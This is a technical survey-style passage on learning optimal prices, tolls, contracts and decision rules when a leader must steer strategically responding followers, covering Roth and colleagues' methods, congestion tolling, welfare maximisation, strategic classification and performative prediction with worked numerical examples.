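The leader's payoff may depend on both his action p and the follower's action x. For each x, let ψ(x) be his payoff from the best p that leads her to choose x. The theorem requires ψ to be concave. The leader does not need a formula for ψ, but he must observe his payoff each time. If several values of p lead to the same x, the steering procedure must also end at the one that is best for him. The seller ensured this by staying away from the boundary of the feasible set. A leader who cares only about the follower's action can ignore this condition, since every such p gives him the same payoff.

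If the action sets are also bounded and convex, and φ and ψ are nowhere too steep, the leader finds an action whose expected payoff is within α of the best possible. Ignoring logarithmic factors, he needs on the order of d^9.5/α⁴ responses, which is the product of three factors:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| d^4.5 | The number of target actions that the search tests |
| d | The steps per target grow with the square of the distance to the right p, which can be proportional to √d |
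| d⁴/α⁴ | The accuracy with which the leader must hit each target |

To bring the follower within ε of a target, the leader must bring the dual function within about ε² of its minimum, which takes subgradient descent about 1/ε⁴ steps. The search method of Belloni and colleagues tolerates errors of only about α/d, so ε must be about α/d and the number of steps becomes about d⁴/α⁴.

This version of the theorem does not cover the buyer who values x units at √x, because √x is infinitely steep at zero. The earlier profit theorem covers her, but its formulas give (d/α)¹⁶ instead of (d/α)⁴.

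### A crowd of drivers as one follower

A road authority sets tolls for thousands of drivers, each minimising her own travel time plus toll. To apply the theorem, Roth and colleagues need to treat the resulting traffic equilibrium as a single follower's choice.

Suppose drivers can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel. If a share x of them takes the bridge, crossing it takes x hours. The remaining 1 − x take the tunnel, which takes 1/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1 − x/2 hours. The two times are equal at x = 2/3, so without tolls two thirds of the drivers take the bridge and everyone spends 2/3 of an hour crossing.

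Now imagine that the drivers join their roads one after another, and add up the delay each would meet at the moment she joins. The total is the potential function,

Φ(x) = x²/2 + (1 − x)/2 + (1 − x)²/4.

The slope of the potential Φ(x) is x − (1 − x/2), the bridge's delay minus the tunnel's. Drivers who switch to the faster route therefore lower the potential, so it is lowest at the equilibrium. A toll τ on the bridge, measured in hours of a driver's time, adds τx to the potential and τ to its slope. If all drivers value an hour equally, the crowd thus acts like one follower with utility −Φ(x) − τx, which has the form the theorem requires.

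The potential is not the total travel time. It is 0.417 at the untolled split and 0.438 at an equal split, but the average delay is lower at the equal split. The average is

x² + (1 − x)(1 − x/2) = 1 − 1.5x + 1.5x²,

which has its minimum of 5/8 at x = 1/2. There the bridge takes 1/2 an hour and the tunnel 3/4, so a toll of 1/4 on the bridge keeps drivers evenly split. The optimal toll charges each driver for the delay she imposes on others, as *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) explains. At an equal split, this is 1/2 on the bridge and 1/4 in the tunnel, and only the difference affects her route.

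The authority cannot calculate this toll, because it does not know how delays grow with traffic. Nor can it safely search over tolls with a method for convex functions:

| Toll on the bridge | Share using the bridge | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 0.667 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7/4 | 0 | 1 |

As the toll rises above 1/4, the delay increases until the toll reaches 1, then stays flat because nobody is left on the bridge. The delay is therefore not a convex function of the toll. The delays at tolls of 1/4 and 7/4 average 0.81, but the delay at the midpoint, a toll of 1, is 1. An authority that started at 7/4 would see no effect from small changes in either direction. However, the average delay is a convex function of the split x.

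The authority therefore searches over traffic patterns and finds tolls for each one by raising the toll on any road that carries more than its target. Suppose the target is an equal split, the step size is 1 and tolls cannot be negative. Starting from zero, the toll on the bridge rises to 0.17, 0.22 and then 0.24, approaching 1/4. Roth and colleagues' general theorem also requires that φ never fall as x grows. −Φ does not meet this condition, but the fixed amount of traffic serves the same purpose, because if no road carries more than its target and the target contains no needless detours, every road must carry exactly its target.

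A similar adjustment works on roads with fixed capacity, where delays come from queues. The authority gradually raises the toll wherever it sees a queue until the queue disappears, according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation. Drivers keep the same routes but pay the toll instead of waiting.

Roth and colleagues' method requires each road's delay to be convex and to rise with traffic at or above a minimum rate. Unlike Bhaskar and colleagues' method, it does not require knowing the form of the delay functions. For m roads, the bound on the number of sets of tolls tried is of order m^11.5/α⁴, or about m^6.5 with the ellipsoid variant when there is no noise. With ten roads and a new set of tolls every week, the ellipsoid variant could take about 60,000 years.

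An authority that sees the delay on every road, not only the average, can do much better. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2024) lets it set tolls that vary with traffic. The authority changes a toll slightly and compares the road's delay at two nearby levels of traffic to estimate how fast delay rises with traffic. It multiplies that slope by the traffic to get the delay that a driver imposes on others. If no driver would respond to a slight change, it first moves the toll to the point where some are about to switch. The number of rounds is of order βF²/ε, where F is the number of roads, ε is the permitted excess delay and β limits how quickly the slopes can change. For ten roads, with β = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

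The guarantees for both methods assume that the authority sees traffic in equilibrium after each change, but drivers who learn only from their own trips may never reach equilibrium. In an example from *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, half the drivers use each route in equilibrium, but drivers who care too little about future trips never try one of the routes. Patient drivers try both, and their traffic approaches the equilibrium.

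### Pay when output depends on luck

An employer who pays by results has the seller's problem in reverse. He sets rates of pay p for d kinds of output, and the worker decides how much of each to aim for. Producing x costs her c(x) in effort, a strongly convex function he does not know, so she expects to gain p·x − c(x). To get x from her, he sets each rate equal to her marginal cost. If his value for each kind of output is v per unit, his expected payoff is then

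v·x − ∇c(x)·x,

which is concave if c is homogeneous, by the same argument as for the seller's profit.

For example, suppose there is one kind of output, worth 1 per unit to him, and aiming for x units costs her x²/2. At a rate of p she aims for p units, so his expected profit is p(1 − p). His best rate is 1/2, which gives him an expected profit of 1/4.

The employer sees what the worker produced but not what she aimed for. Roth and colleagues model the difference as random noise that averages zero at every rate of pay. Suppose the employer wants 0.5 units and pays a rate of 0.3, so the worker aims for 0.3 units, and noise adds or subtracts 0.2 with equal probability. He sees either 0.5 or 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, he leaves the rate unchanged if he sees 0.5 and raises it by 0.2 if he sees 0.1. On average he raises it by 0.1, the same amount as if he could see her aim.

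This works because each step is proportional to the gap between the target and the output, so noise that averages to zero in the output also averages to zero in the step. Small steps limit the effect of any one day's noise, and averaging all the rates he has tried cancels most of the remaining noise. Statisticians call this method stochastic gradient descent.

The employer's payoff is also noisy, so he must repeat a contract to estimate its value. At a rate of 1/2, luck moves his payoff by 0.1 in either direction, and averaging over 100 days reduces the typical error to 0.01. With these repetitions, the total is still of order d^9.5/α⁴.

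### Errors that do not average out

The analysis can allow large swings in the worker's luck because they average out over time, but a follower's errors of choice may not. Roth and colleagues let her choose any action whose utility is within ζ of the best, so her errors are limited in size but can follow any pattern. A buyer who always rounds to the nearest half unit, for example, makes the same error every time she sees the same price, so the seller learns nothing new by repeating that price. Some tolerance is necessary anyway, because the best quantity may be an irrational number, which nobody can order exactly.

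By strong concavity, her choice is within √(2ζ/σ) of her best one. Roth and colleagues guarantee that the leader can bring her within ε of a target only if

ε > 2√(2ζ/σ).

They guarantee his payoff only to within an error α of at least order dλ√(ζ/σ), where λ bounds how fast his payoff changes with her action. More observations do not improve these limits.

Small errors in utility can allow large errors in behaviour. In the running example, σ = 1/4 when the buyer can buy at most one unit. If she ignores differences of half a penny, ζ is 0.005 pounds and the guarantee covers only accuracies worse than 0.4 units. That is more than six times the sixteenth of a unit that the seller would sell under the best plan. To make the limit ten times smaller, her errors would have to cost her a hundred times less.

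### Which followers fail the conditions

Linear utility is not strongly concave. Suppose a buyer values a good at 1 per unit and can buy at most one unit. She buys the whole unit at any price below 1 and nothing at any price above 1. If the seller's target is half a unit, subgradient descent still finds the price that minimises the dual function, which is 1, but at that price she is indifferent between all quantities up to one unit, so she may not buy half a unit.

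A unit-demand buyer, who wants only one item, such as one of ten refrigerator models, causes the same problem. A slight change in prices can move her whole purchase to another model. *Multidimensional Dynamic Pricing for Welfare Maximization* (Roth, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) smooths her average choice by adding random amounts to the prices. The theorem doesn't cover attackers in security games either. An attacker's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities she gives to her targets, so her best response jumps from one target to another.

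On roads whose delay does not depend on traffic, drivers can also switch all at once. Cui and colleagues prevent this by having the authority make every toll rise slightly with traffic, which adds the curvature that constant delays do not provide.

If a buyer's valuation is strongly concave but not homogeneous, LearnPrice still works, but the seller's profit may have several peaks. If profit is within δ of a concave function everywhere, Belloni and colleagues' search can still get within about dδ of the best profit, so small departures from concavity do little harm. In Ji and colleagues' two-peaked example, revenue dips by 0.2 between equal peaks, so it is at least 0.1 away from any concave function. The search then guarantees, at best, revenue within about 0.1 of the maximum.

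If goods do not affect each other's value or cost, Ji and colleagues need neither homogeneity nor a concave profit. Their seller charges the same price for every good, raises it in small equal steps, and records which price earned the most on each good. For one buyer with strongly concave valuations, the number of price lists is proportional to d/ε, where d is the number of goods and ε is the accuracy. Ignoring constants, ten goods and an accuracy of 0.01 require about 1,000 price lists. The method does not help when the best price of one good may depend on the price of another, as with coffee and milk.

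When goods affect each other, the general theorem is practical only for a small number of goods. With three goods and α = 0.1, the formula d^9.5/α⁴ gives about 340 million purchases, which a website with a million sales a day would record in about a year. With ten goods it gives about 30 trillion, which would take the same website more than 80,000 years.

A website's sales also come from many different people, while the theorem assumes one buyer whose tastes never change. If a new buyer came each day, purchases would vary around an average, much as the worker's output does. But Roth and colleagues point out that this average need not maximise any well-behaved utility function, even if every buyer's own utility is concave. They left open the problem of maximising profit from such a population.

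## 2016–2018: many buyers, and welfare that nobody observes

Roth and colleagues had left open the problem of a varied population of buyers. A year later, with Aleksandrs Slivkins, they found that if every buyer has quasi-linear utility and a strongly concave valuation, the average purchase maximises a well-behaved utility function.

### How a crowd acts like one buyer

Suppose a seller gives away an average of x units per buyer, and let V(x) be the highest average value he can create by choosing how to divide them. If he instead charges p, each buyer chooses the bundle that maximises her value minus payment. No buyer's purchase restricts another's, so these choices also maximise the average of value minus payment. The average bundle therefore maximises V(x) − p·x, as if one buyer with the valuation V had chosen it.

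V is also concave. Given the best divisions of x and y, the seller can give each buyer the midpoint of her two bundles. These midpoints add up to the midpoint of x and y, and since each buyer's valuation is concave, their total value is at least the average of V(x) and V(y).

For example, suppose half the buyers value x units at √x and half at 2√x. At price p, the first kind buy 1/(4p²) units and the second kind buy 1/p², so the average purchase is 5/(8p²). A single buyer with the valuation √(5x/2), or about 1.58√x, would buy that average amount. This valuation is higher than 1.5√x, the average of the two valuations, because the second kind buy four times as much as the first.

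The seller can therefore apply the LearnPrice update to each buyer who arrives. One buyer's purchase may be far from the average, but the differences average out over time, as the worker's luck does in the contract problem. To guard against an unlucky run, Roth, Slivkins and colleagues have the seller repeat the search several times, post each resulting price list to many buyers, and keep the one whose average purchase is closest to the target.

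### Climbing welfare by its slope

The seller wants to maximise social welfare, the value of the goods to the buyers minus the cost of making them. A seller might prefer this to profit while trying to expand his market. But he cannot observe welfare, because he sees what people buy and not what it is worth to them.

If the seller could make unlimited units at a fixed cost each, he could charge that cost, and each buyer would buy another unit only if it was worth more to her than it cost to make. But if he can stock only one truckload a day, buyers may want more than he has at that price. Roth, Slivkins and colleagues therefore require the average purchase of each good j to stay within a supply sⱼ. The best prices now depend on how much buyers value the goods, which the seller doesn't know.

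He can find these prices without measuring welfare. The prices that sell an average bundle x are the marginal values of V at x. If c is the list of unit costs, welfare is V(x) − c·x, and its slope is

p − c.

The seller knows both the price and the production cost. If a good sells at 2.50 and costs 1 to make, selling slightly more of it adds about 1.50 of welfare per extra unit.

As in the 2015 method, the seller tries one target bundle after another and finds the prices that sell each. The earlier search chose its targets by their observed payoff. The seller cannot do that here, so he raises the target for each good in proportion to its price minus its cost, without exceeding the supply.

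Suppose the seller in the example above has a cost of 1 per unit and can supply 0.4 units per buyer. He starts with a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1. The last column shows welfare, which he cannot observe.

| Target per buyer | Price that sells it | Price minus cost | Welfare per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.31 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
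| 0.35 | 1.34 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 0.38 | 1.28 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

The next step would take the target to 0.41, so he stops at 0.40 and charges 1.25. With unlimited supply he would have continued until the price reached 1. The best prices are never below cost, because selling less of a good priced below cost would increase welfare. A seller who maximises welfare therefore makes no loss once he has found the best prices.

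For divisible goods, the theorem requires strongly concave valuations that satisfy the earlier limit on steepness, but not homogeneity. With probability at least 1 − δ, the seller finds prices that respect the supply limits and bring welfare within α of the most that a planner who knew every buyer's valuation could achieve by handing out the goods directly. The number of buyers he must observe is polynomial in d, 1/α and log(1/δ), where d is the number of goods. The degree of the polynomial is high, and Roth, Slivkins and colleagues regard the result mainly as a proof of concept.

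They also consider a seller who cannot replenish his stock. One fixed price list is nearly as good as any policy, including one that changes prices as the stock runs down, and the difference per buyer shrinks as the number of buyers grows. This is because welfare is concave in the bundle, so selling two different bundles on alternate days is no better than selling their average every day.

### Random prices for buyers who want one item

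When each buyer wants a single item, such as one refrigerator, the seller may be unable to sell the amount he wants at fixed prices. Suppose every buyer values a refrigerator at 1 and the seller has enough for half of them. All of them will buy at any price below 1, and none will at any price above it. At exactly 1, buyers are indifferent, so sales depend on how they choose. If the seller instead charges 0.99 half the time and 1.01 the other half, he sells to about half the buyers.

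Roth, Slivkins and colleagues turn this into a general method by adding random noise to every price. For each good, the seller draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes G = −ln(−ln U), which has a Gumbel distribution. He then subtracts ηG from the good's price, where η sets the size of the noise. He also draws a G for the option of buying nothing. He cannot price that option, so he adds its ηG to the price of every good instead.

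With this kind of noise, the probability that a buyer chooses good j is proportional to

e^((vⱼ − pⱼ)/η),

where vⱼ is its value to her and pⱼ is its price before the noise. For buying nothing, vⱼ − pⱼ is zero.

Suppose she wants one jar and values coffee at 1.50 and tea at 1.40. Tea has a price of 1 before the noise, and η is 0.1.

| Price of coffee before noise | Choice without noise | Coffee | Tea | Nothing |
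|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Coffee | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 1.10 | Either | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.9% |
| 1.20 | Tea | 26.5% | 72.1% | 1.3% |

Without noise, her purchase jumps from one good to the other at a price of 1.10. Adding noise makes her average purchase change gradually with the price, so the seller can aim for any split between the two goods.

A buyer of divisible goods would choose the same shares if her valuation were

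v·x + ηH(x),

where H(x) is the entropy of the shares, the sum of xⱼ ln(1/xⱼ). Entropy is zero if she puts everything into one option and highest if she divides her purchase equally. It is also strongly concave, so it supplies the curvature that her own valuation lacks. The seller cannot change her valuation, but by randomising his prices he makes her behave on average as if he had. He can then apply the method for divisible goods.

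The noise sometimes leads buyers to choose the wrong item, which reduces welfare by at most η ln(d + 1) per buyer, or 0.11 in the example. Reducing η to 0.009 would lower this limit to 0.01, but buyers' choices would again change sharply with small changes in price, and the seller would need more observations to hit a target. The theorem for single items assumes nothing about what buyers want except an upper limit on their values. It gives a distribution of prices rather than a single list, so the seller must keep randomising after he has finished learning, and two customers may pay different amounts for the same jar.

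### One search over prices

Ji and colleagues removed the search over bundles. They consider m buyers with strongly concave valuations v₁ to vₘ and a seller whose cost c(y) of making a bundle y is convex. To maximise welfare, the seller has to choose a bundle xᵢ for each buyer and a production plan y, with the xᵢ adding up to y. As in LearnPrice, prices can replace this last requirement. The objective becomes

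sum over i of [vᵢ(xᵢ) − p·xᵢ] + [p·y − c(y)].

If production equals purchases, the payments cancel and only welfare remains. Let f(p) be the highest value of this expression when the buyers and the seller all choose freely. It is the sum of the highest utilities the buyers can reach at prices p and the highest profit the seller could make at those prices if he could sell everything he produced.

The best allocation is one of the choices available to the buyers, so f(p) is never below the highest possible welfare. At the right prices, f(p) equals that welfare, and the buyers' free choices achieve it. The seller can therefore try to find these prices by minimising f, which is convex in p.

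If prices rise slightly, the buyers' utilities fall in proportion to what they buy, and the seller's profit rises in proportion to what he would produce. So

y(p) − (x₁(p) + … + xₘ(p))

is a subgradient of f. This is the excess supply. The seller lowers the price of any good he would produce too much of and raises the price of any good that buyers want more of, as in Walras's tâtonnement. He needs no target bundle.

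Suppose the buyer values x units at √x, and making y units costs y². At a price of 1, the seller would like to make half a unit, but she buys only a quarter. With a step size of 0.5, he lowers the price by half the excess supply, to 0.875, and then to 0.82 at the next step. Supply equals demand at a price of about 0.79, where she buys 0.40 units and welfare reaches its maximum of 0.47.

The seller only has to calculate that he would want to make the half unit, not actually make it, so Ji and colleagues assume he knows his cost function. Roth, Slivkins and colleagues also assume known costs, but the profit-maximising seller in the 2015 work didn't need to know his costs because he observed his profit.

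Ji and colleagues' method needs on the order of m²/ε² price changes to bring total welfare within ε of the best. They say the 2015 method can need as many as 1/ε⁶ when used to maximise welfare. With one buyer and an error of 0.01, that is 10,000 price changes against a trillion, ignoring constants. With constants included, their formula gives about 820,000 instead of 10,000 for the buyer with value √x, a limit of one unit and a cost of 1 per unit. Part of the gain over the 2015 method comes from accelerated gradient descent, a faster method that works on functions without kinks. If f has kinks, the seller smooths it by adding a little curvature to his cost function in the calculations.

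The number of buyers matters less than m² suggests, because ε is the error in the total across all buyers. If the seller accepts an error of 0.01 per buyer, the bound is the same for a hundred buyers as for one.

In a second version, each buyer arrives once, in random order. After every purchase, the seller compares what the buyer bought with an equal share of what he would produce for everyone, and changes his prices. Valuations need only be continuous, and the total loss includes welfare lost during learning. With m buyers and n goods, this loss is at most of order √(mn), so the loss per buyer shrinks as more buyers arrive. If some buyers choose badly, the guarantee worsens only by the total utility they lose.

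### Why profit is harder

The seller sees his profit after every sale and never sees welfare, yet welfare is easier to maximise. To improve his prices, he needs to know which way to move. For one good with marginal cost c, the slope of welfare with respect to quantity is p − c, whereas the slope of profit is

p − c + x × (change in price per extra unit sold).

The last term is negative, because he has to lower the price on every unit to sell one more. From a single purchase he learns the price at which she buys x, but not how far he would have to lower it to sell more. In the running example, at a price of 1, the slope of welfare is 0 and the slope of profit is −0.5. He can read the slope of welfare from his price list, but to find the slope of profit he has to compare sales at different prices.

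Even with that information he might stop at the wrong place, because profit can have several peaks. Welfare is concave in the bundle whenever the valuations are concave and the cost is convex, so any peak it has is the highest. In Ji and colleagues' example, the seller earns the most by selling either one unit or two, and less in between, so describing profit in terms of quantity does not help as it did for √x. Welfare in this market is highest only at two units, the most the buyer can use.

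Homogeneity solves this problem for a population only if every buyer's valuation has the same degree. V then has that degree too, and revenue is a fixed share of V. If the degrees differ, profit can have two peaks. Suppose the seller, with a cost of 1 per unit, serves one buyer who values x units at √x and another who values them at 1.11x^0.95. His total profit is 0.066 at a price of 1.05, 0.048 at 1.25 and 0.063 at 2. If he starts at 2 and makes small changes, he will never find the lower, more profitable price.

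If goods do not affect each other's value or cost, the grid of prices that Ji and colleagues use for one buyer also works for m buyers. With n goods, the grid requires on the order of mn/ε price lists, where ε is the error in total profit. Their lower bound, of order n/ε, holds even for a single buyer.

The proof of the lower bound uses a buyer who takes 1/p units at any price p between 1 and 2.72, so every such price brings in 1. This range divides into about a hundred bands, each 1% wide. Raising her marginal value slightly over a narrow range of quantities can make a price at the top of one band bring in 1.01, while she buys the same as before at every price outside the band. A seller who has not tried a price in that band cannot know about the extra revenue, so he needs about a hundred prices to get within 0.01 of the best. With ten goods, he can test one price for each good at the same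 time, but the errors add up, so he must get within about 0.001 on each good, which takes about 1,000 price lists.

The change that creates the extra revenue adds only about 0.00005 to the value she gets from a full unit, so a seller who maximises welfare can ignore it. But revenue depends on the slope of her valuation, which can change noticeably over a narrow range even when the valuation hardly changes.

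### Expected profit up to 2026

Roth, Slivkins and colleagues left open whether a seller could maximise revenue from a varied population without assuming that all valuations are homogeneous of the same degree. Later work has solved some cases.

For a single item, *Pricing Query Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2021) shows that a seller who sees only whether each buyer accepts the offered price needs on the order of 1/ε³ offers for an error of ε. The lower bound again uses a case in which one price is slightly better than many equally good others. The seller must check about 1/ε prices, and because buyers vary, each price takes about 1/ε² offers. An error of 0.01 therefore requires about a million buyers, ignoring constants. In February 2026, *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* studied guarantees expressed as a share of the best revenue, also for a single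 item.

With several items, computation is a separate obstacle. In *The Complexity of Optimal Multidimensional Pricing*, Chen, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013) considered buyers who each want one item and whose values for different items are independent. They proved that finding the best prices is NP-hard, even if the seller knows the distribution of values and each item has only three possible values. So no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the best prices unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

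*Learning Optimal Posted Prices for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (Teng and Wang, 2025) shows that a seller can still learn nearly optimal prices for n items with independent values from about n²/ε³ offers, where ε is the error. For ten items and an error of 0.01, that is about 100 million offers. Each offer tests the price of one item on one buyer, which a shop could do by pricing every other item too high to buy. Independence is a strong assumption, since someone who would pay a lot for one refrigerator would probably pay a lot for another.

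*Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that revenue is concave, though it lets demand for several products change over time. This assumption fails even for the buyer with value √x if the seller searches over prices, because the revenue from her is 1/(4p), which is convex in the price p.

Bracale and Michailidis (2026), in *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities*, assume neither concave revenue nor homogeneous valuations. Their seller offers one product to a fixed group of consumers who influence each other's purchases, and he can charge each of them a different price. He tries random prices, fits an increasing curve to each consumer's responses, and then charges the prices that would earn the most if the curves were right. In the smoothest case, his total regret after T rounds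 is of order T^¾, up to a logarithmic factor, so his average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But he must already know who influences whom and how sensitive each consumer is to price. He must also find the best prices for the fitted curves, and the revenue they predict may have many local peaks.

None of these methods would help a grocer whose customers differ and whose goods affect each other's value, as coffee and milk do. No one appears to have found a method that guarantees him near-optimal expected profit after a polynomial number of purchases, unless he can assume that all his customers' valuations are homogeneous of the same degree.

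## 2018–2021: decision rules that people adapt to

A bank that scores loan applicants has a problem like the grocer's. It publishes a rule that weights each feature of an application, such as income or the number of credit cards, and applicants adapt to it. Someone who is likely to default may open new accounts to look safer. The bank sees the features she shows and later learns whether she repaid, but it doesn't see what her features would have been without the rule or how much money or effort she spent changing them.

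Earlier models of this game, called strategic classification, assumed that the learner knew these costs and the distribution of true features. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, dropped both assumptions in work that they presented in June 2018. Each round of their model has four steps:

1. The bank commits to a list of weights, b.
2. An applicant arrives with true features x.
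3. She shows the bank features z, which give her a score of b·z. If she is a bad risk, she picks the z that maximises b·z − f(z − x), where f is the cost of the change. If she is a good risk, she shows x.
4. The bank sees z, learns which kind of applicant she was, and incurs a loss.

One of the losses they consider is the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the score for a good risk and 1 plus the score for a bad one, but never below zero. They assume that only bad risks alter their features, because otherwise the best rule might work well only if good risks altered theirs too. Applicants can arrive in any order and each can have her own costs, but none looks ahead to later rounds.

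### When the bank's loss is convex

For fixed features, the hinge loss is convex in the weights. It may not be once the features depend on the weights. Dong and colleagues prove that it stays convex if the cost f is

- positive for every change except no change,
- convex, and
- homogeneous of some degree r above 1.

The squared distance between z and x meets all three conditions, with r = 2. A cost proportional to the distance does not, because r is then 1. Each further step would add the same cost, so an applicant who gained from changing her features at all would change them without limit.

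The proof uses homogeneity much as the profit theorem did. Let f*(b) be the most that an applicant can gain from altering her features, after costs. For any particular change w, the gain is b·w − f(w), which is linear in b. The highest of many linear functions is convex, so f* is convex. Its slope is the change she chooses, and it is homogeneous of degree s, where 1/r + 1/s = 1. By Euler's theorem, her change therefore adds s f*(b) to her score, which becomes

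b·x + s f*(b).

This is convex in b, and so is the bank's loss, which rises with the score of a bad risk.

Suppose there is one feature, with a true value of 1 for good risks and −1 for bad risks, and the bank gives it a weight b between 0 and 1. If changing the feature by w lowers a bad risk's utility by w²/4, she raises it by 2b, which adds 2b² to her score. The bank's loss is 1 − b on a good risk and 1 − b + 2b² on a bad one. For one of each, the total is 2 − 2b + 2b², which is lowest at b = 1/2.

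### Finding the slope from the loss alone

The bank cannot calculate this total, because it knows neither the true features nor the cost. It can still calculate the slope of its loss for applicants who are good risks, because they show their true features, but for bad risks it observes only the loss itself.

Dong and colleagues therefore have the bank shift its weights slightly, by a distance δ in a random direction S, before each applicant arrives. If she turns out to be a bad risk, the bank estimates the slope as

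(d/δ) × loss × S,

where d is the number of features. It then takes a small step against the slope.

In the example, suppose the current weight is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The bank posts either 0.6, with a loss of 1.12 on a bad risk, or 0.4, with a loss of 0.92. Its slope estimates are 11.2 and −9.2. Each is far from the true slope of 1, but their average is 1. The slope for a good risk is −1, so on average the bank stays at 0.5, the best weight.

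With n applicants and d features, the expected Stackelberg regret is at most of order √d × n^¾ if a fixed share of applicants alter their features, and √n if none do. For one feature and 10,000 applicants, the first bound is 1,000, or 0.1 per applicant, ignoring constants. Halving the regret per applicant takes 16 times as many applicants. The bank must also learn the true type of everyone it scores, but a real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

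### Ordinary regret and Stackelberg regret

Suppose the bank had instead treated the features it saw as fixed. At a weight of 0.5, a bad risk shows a feature of 0, so the bank would conclude that her score is 0 at any weight and that the slope of the loss on her is 0. Only the good risk's slope of −1 would remain, so the bank would raise the weight.

Ordinary regret, also called external regret, contains the same mistake, because it judges every other rule on the features that applicants actually showed. Stackelberg regret lets them respond afresh. For one good and one bad risk, the two measures give:

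| Weight | Feature a bad risk shows | Total loss | Stackelberg regret | Ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 2.000 | 0.500 | 0 |

A bank that drives its ordinary regret per applicant to zero ends up near a weight of 1, the worst of the three. At that weight, bad risks look exactly like good ones. No other weight would do better on those features, so the bank sees no reason to change its weight.

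Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove that the conflict can be unavoidable. In their model, people can move their features by at most a fixed distance, and the learner counts its mistakes. They construct a case with two possible rules and these error rates:

| | People respond to rule A | People respond to rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A's errors | 20% | 90% |
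| Rule B's errors | 5% | 25% |

A learner who always uses rule A has the lowest error rate that a fixed rule can achieve once people adapt to it, but on the features he sees, rule B's error rate would have been 15 percentage points lower. If he switches to B, people adapt and his error rate rises to 25%. A would do far worse on the new features, so B now looks like the better rule. If a sequence of rules has sublinear regret when the comparison accounts for how people adapt, its regret on the observed features grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and vice versa.

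Stackelberg regret and ordinary regret don't always conflict. Chen and colleagues show that if the follower's response to the leader's actual rule always hurts the leader at least as much as her response to any other rule would, Stackelberg regret is at most ordinary regret, so standard algorithms that keep ordinary regret low also keep Stackelberg regret low. If her response to the actual rule always helps the leader the most, the inequality is reversed, and low ordinary regret does not bound Stackelberg regret. Loan applicants fit neither case, because they want a high score and don't care about the bank's loss. At a weight of 0.5, for example, the bank would lose more if a bad risk altered her feature as much as she does at a weight of 1.

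Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm, Grinder, that achieves low Stackelberg regret without needing a convex loss. If people can move their features by at most δ, their true features lie within δ of the features the learner observes, and their response to any other rule lies within 2δ of them. The learner can work out how a rule it did not use would have classified a person if that rule's boundary is more than 2δ from the observed features. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, apart from factors that depend on how finely the responses divide up the possible rules. With d features, the computation can grow like T^d, so the method is practical only when d is very small.

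### Stable rules and optimal rules

A decision rule can change the data even when nobody is gaming it. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study both gaming and effects like this one in *Performative Prediction*. They do not model anyone's utility, and assume only that similar rules produce similar data.

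They call a rule performatively stable if no other rule has a lower expected loss on the data that this rule produces. They call it performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower expected loss when each rule is evaluated on the data it produces. In the example above, a weight of 1 is stable and a weight of 1/2 is optimal.

Institutions often refit their rules to the latest data, which can lead them to a stable rule that is not optimal. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, which can stand for repayment. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of strong and weak applicants. It predicts that a strong applicant will repay with probability 1/2 + θ and a weak one with probability 1/2 − θ. Favourable predictions bring cheaper loans, so strong applicants actually repay with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ and weak ones with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ.

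| θ | Predicted repayment, strong group | Actual repayment, strong group | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.189 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 0.33 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

At each refit the bank adopts the repayment rate it has just seen, so its prediction moves down the table towards 75% and stops there. The bank would make smaller errors by predicting 83.3%, even though that is too high, because more extreme predictions push the two groups further apart and make repayment easier to predict. This optimal rule is best only for the bank's accuracy, and 23.3% of weak applicants repay under it, compared with 25% under the stable rule.

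Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable rule if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the rule. In the example, each refit reduces the distance to the stable rule by a factor of five. They also show that every stable rule is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, so the bank loses little by refitting if people barely react. Here ε limits how far the data move when the rule changes, L limits how much the loss changes with the data, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature.

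If people's reactions change abruptly with the rule, there may be no stable rule. Suppose a forecaster predicts how crowded a road will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone avoids the road if he predicts 1/2 or more, so the true figure is 0, and everyone takes it if he predicts less, so the figure is 1. If he refits by setting each new forecast to the last observed figure, his forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

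The forecaster can still find a stable mixture of forecasts. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that if an algorithm has low ordinary regret, choosing at random among all the rules it has used is nearly stable, however people respond. On the road, he could alternate between 0.49 and 0.50. The road is then full half the time, and no single forecast would have done noticeably better on those days. Low ordinary regret is therefore useful as a sign of stability, though not of optimality.

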